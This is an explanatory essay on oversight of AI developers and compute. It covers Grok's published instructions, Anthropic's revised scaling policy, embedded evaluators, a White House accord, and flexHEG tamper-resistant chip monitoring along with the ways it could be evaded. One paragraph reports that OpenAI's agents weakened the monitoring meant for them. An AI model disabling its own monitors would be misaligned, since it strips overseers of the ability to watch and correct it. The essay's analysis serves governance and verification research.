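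The remedies xAI announced in May did little in July. Extra review cannot prevent a bad change that the reviewers approve, and the published instructions would not have revealed a fault in other code. The update was active for 16 hours, until about 3 pm on 8 July, even though xAI had promised constant monitoring. xAI then removed the old code and published new instructions.

It is also unclear how much the instructions could have affected Grok's behavior. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying model. But on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok's political extremes through the instructions, and that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). The two statements are compatible if training had made the model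 prone to such an outburst and the update triggered it.

### Does the published text match the running one?

Publishing the instructions does not prove that Grok is using them. The text on GitHub is a copy, and Grok gets its instructions from xAI's computers. Someone who gets around the review could change the instructions on those computers and leave the published copy alone. xAI could make Grok load its instructions only from the public copy, but outsiders would still have to trust that it had done so. The nuclear agency's cameras sign every picture, but xAI's May announcement offered no comparable way to connect Grok's answers with the published text.

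An outsider could give the same model the published instructions and compare its answers with Grok's replies on X. However, a model can answer the same question differently each time, so a small change to the instructions would be hard to detect. People noticed the change in May because Grok talked about South Africa to users who had asked about baseball, but an instruction to be slightly kinder to one politician might go unnoticed for months.

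Even the correct text of the instructions is only part of what controls the model. The Decoder reports that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the instructions had not changed. Further training or other software might explain the difference. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about these other controls.

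Publication is still useful because outsiders can see and discuss the changes xAI does disclose. In July, xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. Willison (2025) could link to the exact change xAI made in response, which told the model to rely on its own analysis. To show that the model was using this text, xAI would need something like attestation, which gives outsiders cryptographic proof of what a computer is running.

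### Agents and the software that watches them

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened monitoring meant for them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A monitored party should therefore not have permission to edit its monitor, for the same reason that industrial plants keep safety controllers separate from ordinary controls. People still have to repair and update the monitor, so that permission should belong to staff who are not relying on the agent to finish the job.

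### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was the first policy of its kind and that 11 other companies later adopted similar ones. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards. If Anthropic could not put them in place in time, it would pause development and deployment.

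The pledge always had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. This clause was in a footnote, and many people thought the pledge was firmer than it was.

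In version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge. According to Slashdot's summary of a TIME report, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the board approved the new policy unanimously. The policy commits Anthropic to delay development only if the company believes both that it leads in AI and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match better ones at other companies if the cost was similar.

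The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not promise to meet. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the danger from its models and explains why the company decided to proceed. Outside experts must review the report only in certain circumstances, which Williams and Freund consider narrow.

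### The company's reasons

Anthropic says the thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the result was unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

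Anthropic also argued that one company could not meet the hardest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in, but American politics had turned towards economic competition. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". On this argument, less careful companies would take the lead if Anthropic paused alone.

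The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report this as one of the company's justifications. Guards on factory machines create a similar problem when they make a job impossible, since a rule that is too burdensome encourages people to get round it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's policy, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and accepted that the company was responsible for giving a different impression. In his view, rigid commitments are useful only if the people who write them predict the future correctly. Otherwise, staff may waste effort on the wrong precautions or follow the letter of the policy instead of its purpose.

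This is the repair objection applied to a policy instead of a device. As in the earlier comparison of sealed and alterable monitors, sealing is a bad choice if the original rules are likely to be wrong, and Karnofsky thinks rules written years ahead of the technology often are. But sealing is a better choice the more often overseers spoil good rules, and a company that would lose money by pausing is more likely to spoil them than an overseer with nothing at stake.

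The timing of the change supports this concern. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching further thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to prepare the expected safeguards by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. Anthropic therefore gave up the pledge as it was becoming likely to require such a delay. This shows that the pledge could not bind the company once its leaders had come to think that following it was wrong. It does not prove bad faith, because the faults in a rule also become clearer as the time to apply it approaches.

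### The critics' reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, replied that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes him asking people to remember that he had been right to call it "empty". That is an overstatement if he meant that the policy had no effect. Karnofsky credits it with better defences against people trying to trick Claude into helping with weapons, and says those defences needed something very like the policy.

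Williams and Freund argue that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, going ahead without adequate safeguards would have drawn public criticism and perhaps government action. If Anthropic instead admitted in a report that the risk was too high but justified the release anyway, it would attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding the new reports.

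They still came to view the revision more favourably, mainly because they prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep. But they point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports.

Anthropic's earlier changes were sometimes harder to spot. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not fully defined the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The main list of changes left out the removal of the promise, which readers could find only in a marked-up document linked from the same page.

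Anthropic now keeps an archive of goals that it has completed or substantially changed. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the original wording of one goal, which was to find weaknesses in Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and recorded it as complete on 6 October. The archive makes changes much easier to see. But Anthropic decides whether it has met each goal, and because it also maintains the archive, outsiders would need their own copies to detect an unannounced edit.

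On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic did this although its old pledge to pause no longer applied. Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely even under the old policy. However, the old pledge covered development as well as release, and Anthropic can end the new pause when it chooses.

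### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

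Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Can the evaluator publish? |
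|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with approval |
| 2 | More information | Yes, but the company can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | On similar terms to level 2 |

METR is at the third level. Anthropic cannot veto its findings and can require only narrow redactions. But a redaction can hide the evidence that readers need to judge a finding, and METR has to challenge it without revealing what it covers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's Risk Report, is at the first level, where the company could keep an unwelcome finding from being published.

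OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering particular assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's promise.

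Apollo, for example, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will look for signs that models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and test whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

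OpenAI also has some control over whom Apollo talks to. If an employee not on an approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also objected that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

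The restriction on conversations is serious because employees may know about problems that an assessor misses. At West Coast Railway, crews knew that people opened the isolating cock, but an assessor who reviewed the company's management system found no weakness. An employee who knows about a similar habit at an AI company may not want to report it through their employer. OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked on safety, including one who had been its technical contact for outside investigators. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees more cautious.

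Each company chooses its own evaluators and can decline to renew their access. Apollo's access ends after four months unless OpenAI agrees to extend it. Like the nuclear inspectors, the evaluators can report a problem but have no power to stop the company. Shutting them out would be hard to hide, since they could tell the public that they had lost access. That would embarrass a company that had advertised the arrangement, but the company may mind this less than losing a lead over its competitors.

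### The White House accord and Illinois's audits

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee these measures.

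The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it is not a new law and neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and a narrow set of tests and still claim to comply.

The accord has had some effect. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four agreements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But any signatory can stop complying without breaking a law, and a later president could abandon the accord. The board committee might stop managers from ignoring a fault in the monitoring, but it is less likely to protect a rule that the whole board wants to change. Anthropic's board, for example, unanimously dropped the pledge to pause.

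Illinois plans to require audits from 2028. An AI company cannot end a legal requirement by changing its own policy or letting a contract expire. It can lobby the state legislature to repeal the law, ask a court to strike it down or urge Congress to override it, but others make those decisions, largely in public. The audits could still be weak if companies can choose auditors who depend on them for business. Until the audits begin, Illinois's requirement does not stop a company from ending the voluntary checks.

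## Proposed sealed hardware for monitoring AI computing

Outside evaluators at an AI company depend largely on what the company's own computers report. A company or government that wanted to hide the training of a forbidden model could falsify those reports. Some researchers want to put sealed monitors next to the AI chips so that a regulator or treaty partner could check what the chips are doing even if their owner tries to hide it.

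Chips are a promising place for a monitor because an advanced model needs thousands of them, they use a lot of power and only a few companies can make them. But an inspector who walks through a data centre can't see whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To prove which, the owner would have to reveal code and data that may be trade or military secrets. A neutral inspector could examine them and report only whether the owner had kept the rules, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find one that all the major powers trusted (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025).

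A proposed design called flexHEG would monitor AI computing by putting each AI chip in a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small computer that watches what the chip does. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the study that proposed the design.

### The guarantee processor

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. It reads the data and instructions that pass in and out of the chip, checks them against a rule and signs a short statement of the result. For example, it could certify that a developer had used less than a certain amount of computation to train a model, without revealing the exact amount or any other details.

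*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends placing the monitoring device on the only path by which data can reach the chip. The paper calls this arrangement an interlock, like the switch on a factory guard, except that it inspects data instead of a door. If the device only observed the data from outside that path, the chip's owner could feed it false readings. Placing it on the path meets Anderson's requirement that a monitor must always be invoked. Anderson also requires that people be able to check the monitor completely, which is a reason to use a separate processor with a published design, since an AI chip is very complicated and its maker keeps the design secret.

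The most promising place for the interlock is the network card, which connects the chip to others in the data centre. Engineers could replace the card without waiting for a redesigned chip. But most of the chip's data never passes through the card. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory but can send only about 128 gigabytes a second towards the wider network. The guarantee processor would therefore also read samples of the chip's memory and repeat some of the chip's calculations to check whether the results match.

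### The enclosure

Without an enclosure, the owner could rewire the board to bypass the guarantee processor. The enclosure's wall would contain a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical properties would change if someone drilled through the wall. Other sensors would detect lasers, radiation, and sudden changes in voltage or temperature, and a battery would keep them working when the power was off.

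If the sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure erases the chip's secret keys. Erasure makes more sense here than in a smoke alarm because outsiders rely on the chip's signature, and a chip without its key can't certify anything. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip should also send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that someone can investigate any chip that stops sending it.

A chip that has lost its key can still calculate, so if the monitor must prevent forbidden work as well as report it, the enclosure also has to destroy the chip. It could do this with a surge of voltage, thousands of microscopic fuses or a reactive powder that burns the circuits. The design keeps this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so nobody can trigger it remotely.

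Repairs are a serious problem because an engineer who opens the enclosure breaks its seal. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, the work stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one around each chip, but something inside it is more likely to break. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare chips that can take over. The enclosure must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip, and every hole for air or cooling liquid is a possible way in for a probe.

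### Attestation

When xAI published Grok's instructions, outsiders could not tell whether Grok was using them. Attestation addresses this kind of problem. When a computer starts, its hardware calculates a hash of the software it is loading, which is a short number that changes if anything in the software changes. The hardware signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

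Nvidia's Blackwell chips already support outside checks. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the main processor and the GPU, or AI chip, each produce a signed report, and the GPU releases the session's keys only after an outsider's checks succeed. The chips also encrypt the data they send one another. Earlier chips offered this protection only to a single GPU, so they were little use for checking training runs that need thousands.

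Attestation shows which software the computer loaded, but not whether someone has opened the case. Petrie and Aarne point out that Nvidia did not claim its system was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. Cloud companies use such systems mainly to protect customers' secrets from other people with access to the machine, but in treaty inspection the owner is the suspect. An owner can also switch attestation off and then do forbidden work. FlexHEG is meant to address both problems with an enclosure around the chip and a processor the owner can't leave out.

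### Counting computation across many chips

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), or basic arithmetic steps. Regulators rely on developers' own figures. A developer could say that 80 per cent of its data centre was serving customers when the whole building was training one model, or describe one large training run as several unrelated small ones.

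Petrie and Aarne show how interlocks could produce a total that is harder to fake:

1. The operator turns every chip off and on to clear its memory. Each interlock takes a new identity number and sets its count to zero.
2. As a chip works, its interlock counts the operations.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its log, which lists every chip whose work could have influenced the data and how much each had done.
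4. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher count.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log would list 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, giving the correct total of 3,000. A log of a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, much less than the data they exchange.

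A developer might try to get round the count by saving a half-trained model and bringing it back later as "outside data" for a new run that starts from zero. The interlock therefore records the hash and size of everything that enters. An auditor must confirm where the data came from, or it has to wait. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ would need ten runs and nine waits, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and give 30 months.)

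The interlocks can also turn their measurements into evidence by signing the log, which the developer then shows to a regulator. They can enforce a limit by stopping the work when the measured total reaches it.

The example assumes that each interlock can measure how much computation its chip has done. The interlock could use the chip's built-in counters, the instructions sent to the chip or the chip's power consumption, but the counters are only as trustworthy as the chip. The limit will also become outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year.

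### Who signs a change of rules

FlexHEG's rules are in software that authorised people can replace. The guarantee processor holds a list of n signatories. When it receives an update, it calculates the update's hash and checks each signature against the list, ignoring duplicates and signatures from anyone not listed. It installs the update if at least k of the n have signed. Minor changes, such as adjusting a limit within a fixed range, could require fewer signatures than a new system. An update can also change the list of signatories.

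An owner who disliked a stricter rule could avoid it by never installing it. To prevent this, each version of a flexHEG chip's rules expires, perhaps after three months, and the chip then stops until the owner installs the next version. It won't accept an older one.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that, under a treaty, a few major states or groups of states act as approvers. All of them would have to sign any new rules. If they could not agree, a majority could extend the existing rules so that the chips kept running.

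### Captured and colluding signatories

The design aims for a monitor that people can correct but no single party can alter. How well it works depends on how many signatures a change needs and how independent the signatories are. If a change needs k of n signatures, any k signatories can impose a rule together, and any n − k + 1 can block one.

The earlier model of sealed and alterable monitors can show the trade-off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five signatories and the rules start out wrong with probability 0.1. Each signatory would sign a needed correction with probability 0.9 and a harmful change to good rules with probability 0.2. If nobody could change the rules, the probability that they were wrong would stay at 0.1.

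| Signatures needed | Signatories who can block a change | Chance of wrong rules if all five decide independently | Chance if three always vote together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.053 | 0.190 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.014 | 0.076 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.041 | 0.034 |

If the five signers decide independently, requiring four signatures works best because it stops most harmful changes and allows most corrections. If three of them form a bloc, requiring all five signatures is safest. Requiring only three is then worse than sealing the rules permanently, because the bloc can approve any change on its own.

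Aarne and Petrie give the example of a colluding majority that might slow down a type of chip one rival relies on. They expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. But a state with a veto can also block necessary restrictions, so the rules will be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver wants. If the old rules couldn't be extended, a state with a veto could also demand concessions while everyone's chips approached their expiry date. Letting a majority extend the old rules reduces this threat, although with three approvers, any two could still refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

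If one signature were enough to extend a rule, a state could publicly agree to a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for chips in a hidden data centre. Inspectors could have every chip attest which version it was running, but the state might claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a sealed device that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research.

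A single state could do even more damage if it secretly found a way to defeat the controls on its own chips. It could then veto changes to the rules and leave its rivals bound by restrictions it had escaped. Aarne and Petrie concede that this possibility alone could make binding rules unacceptable to many important states. They think an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only reported how they were used and never blocked any use. A state that caught another cheating could then respond at once, without first having to break into its own chips, but any state could also leave the agreement just as quickly.

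If all the signatories conspire, requiring their signatures doesn't protect anyone else. Aarne and Petrie propose a minimum set of guarantees that no update can remove, such as the right to run anything on a small group of chips. This would be hard to build, and if someone found a security flaw in the permanent part, nobody could force owners to install a fix.

### Three tiers of adversary

Ansari argues that it makes little sense to call such hardware tamper-proof without saying who might attack it.

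| Adversary | Likely methods | What the hardware should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Altering software, disguising forbidden work, exploiting errors in licence checks | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| Well-funded groups that are not states | Reading keys from tiny changes in power use, using voltage jolts to skip a check | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| States | Opening chips and editing their circuits, planting a backdoor in the factory | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

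Petrie and Aarne accept that states can probably get into today's best enclosures, but argue that the hardware only has to make cheating not worthwhile, and that inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would make it harder to get away with. Ansari adds that a state laboratory could open a few chips but would find it too expensive to edit thousands one by one. This is a good reply if the state wants to exceed a limit on computing, since it would need thousands of chips. It doesn't help much against the theft of a secret model, for which one compromised chip may be enough. A backdoor planted in the factory would also spread to every chip without extra work.

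Ansari concludes that tamper evidence, as with nuclear seals, is a better standard than absolute tamper-proofing. This seems right for a treaty whose members mainly want to know whether the others are cheating. It isn't enough for chips meant to prevent forbidden training, because the tampering may be discovered only after the training ends. Petrie and Aarne therefore ask for tamper evidence when the aim is verification and for an enclosure that disables the chip when the aim is enforcement.

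Ansari also rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI computing, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Regulators could already use cloud companies' records to monitor firms in their own countries. Most of the tools that a treaty would need are less mature. Counters built into chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches all need more research, and a system that requires several parties to approve each training run is speculative. A treaty would also need physical inspections, which could start now. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, so secret government projects may be further ahead.

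There may also be too little time to deploy the hardware. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and four more years to spread it widely. If work began in early 2027, it would be in wide use between mid-2032 and 2035. But governments can require such hardware only while a few manufacturers dominate, and Ansari thinks that dominance could end by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one.

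### Hardware that rivals can check together

Each side in a treaty will worry that the other has built a secret way into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie recommend publishing the design and making the designers justify every choice to the other side's experts. If the two sides still don't trust each other, each could make its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless both processors gave the same output. Each side could also build one of two nested enclosures.

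Requiring two processors from different makers to agree prevents either maker from secretly approving forbidden work, but it also lets either maker stop the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors that decide by majority vote, much like those in the Triconex safety controller.

Factory inspectors would look for devices that differ from the published design. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart about one in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of picking at least one would be 63 per cent. With 100 compromised devices it would be under 10 per cent, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the fault.

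Another approach is to put less trust in the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, covers enclosures of different sizes and ways for rival states to jointly verify hardware and code. One of its schemes needs only simple, single-purpose monitoring devices in each country's data centres, plus one data centre, verified by both sides, that would check sensitive material without revealing it to either. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

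*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a possible design in which taps on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would record hashes of all the data that crossed. An auditor could later choose some of these hashes and require the owner to send the original data to a checking facility. The owner couldn't substitute harmless data, because its hash wouldn't match. The taps would use passive fibre splitters, which divide the light in a cable, so neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other.

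This plan would make repairs easier, because engineers could replace a broken chip without opening a sealed case around it. But the taps monitor only the data that enters and leaves. They are meant to make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of undeclared work, and would not stop the work itself. A gateway would also have to block hidden signals, such as messages coded in the timing of the data.

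### Cost and abuse of power

Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy regulations and 20 per cent with strong political backing. For a data centre that cost $10 billion, 5 per cent would be $500 million. These figures are targets, and nobody knows what a finished system would cost. They also calculate that encrypting the H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take computing power equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's own, and encrypting all its memory traffic would take about 11 per cent.

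The political objection is harder to answer. Whoever controls the rules decides who may use advanced AI, and a government could use that power against its critics, a rival country or a competitor of companies it favours. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot switch off a country's reactors remotely, and expects countries that import chips to resist giving anyone this power over their computing.

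Aarne and Petrie reply that the rules should cover only specialised AI chips, never personal devices, and that changes should need the consent of several states. Where the hardware only verifies claims, an owner can refuse an improper request. They add that governments will not adopt anything like flexHEG unless they believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology, in which case they will impose some kind of oversight anyway. This last argument is reasonable, but it supports verification better than enforcement, because an owner can't refuse a rule that stops the chip.

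### What exists by late 2026

FlexHEG's designers wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, a date it will almost certainly miss.

| Part of the system | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attestation and encrypted links between chips | Working on Nvidia's Blackwell chips |
| Guarantee processor | An early prototype measures power use; nobody had made the full design by April 2026 |
| Secure enclosure for AI chips | Design options, with no physical attack tests by April 2026; sealed cases exist for small cryptographic devices |
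| Counting computation across chips | A written procedure |
| Approval of rule changes by several parties | A written procedure; digital signatures themselves are in everyday use |
| Taps on a data centre's cables | A design and a rough cost estimate |
| Data centre that rival states verify together | A proposal |
| Monitoring a chip's electric current from outside | Tested on a GPU |

Measurements of electric current provide the most direct evidence that an outsider could catch a dishonest owner. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a coil around a GPU's power supply and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned the patterns of current for the permitted uses, idling and answering requests, and flagged anything else as suspicious. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of recording in which the GPU was training a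 model, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds.

A government with a large technical staff might well find a sixth disguise. False alarms could be a more immediate problem. The program raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few for a reliable rate, but if every GPU in a data centre of 10,000 produced them that often, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour. They would have to find a quick way to check each alarm or make the program less sensitive, which would make it easier to deceive.
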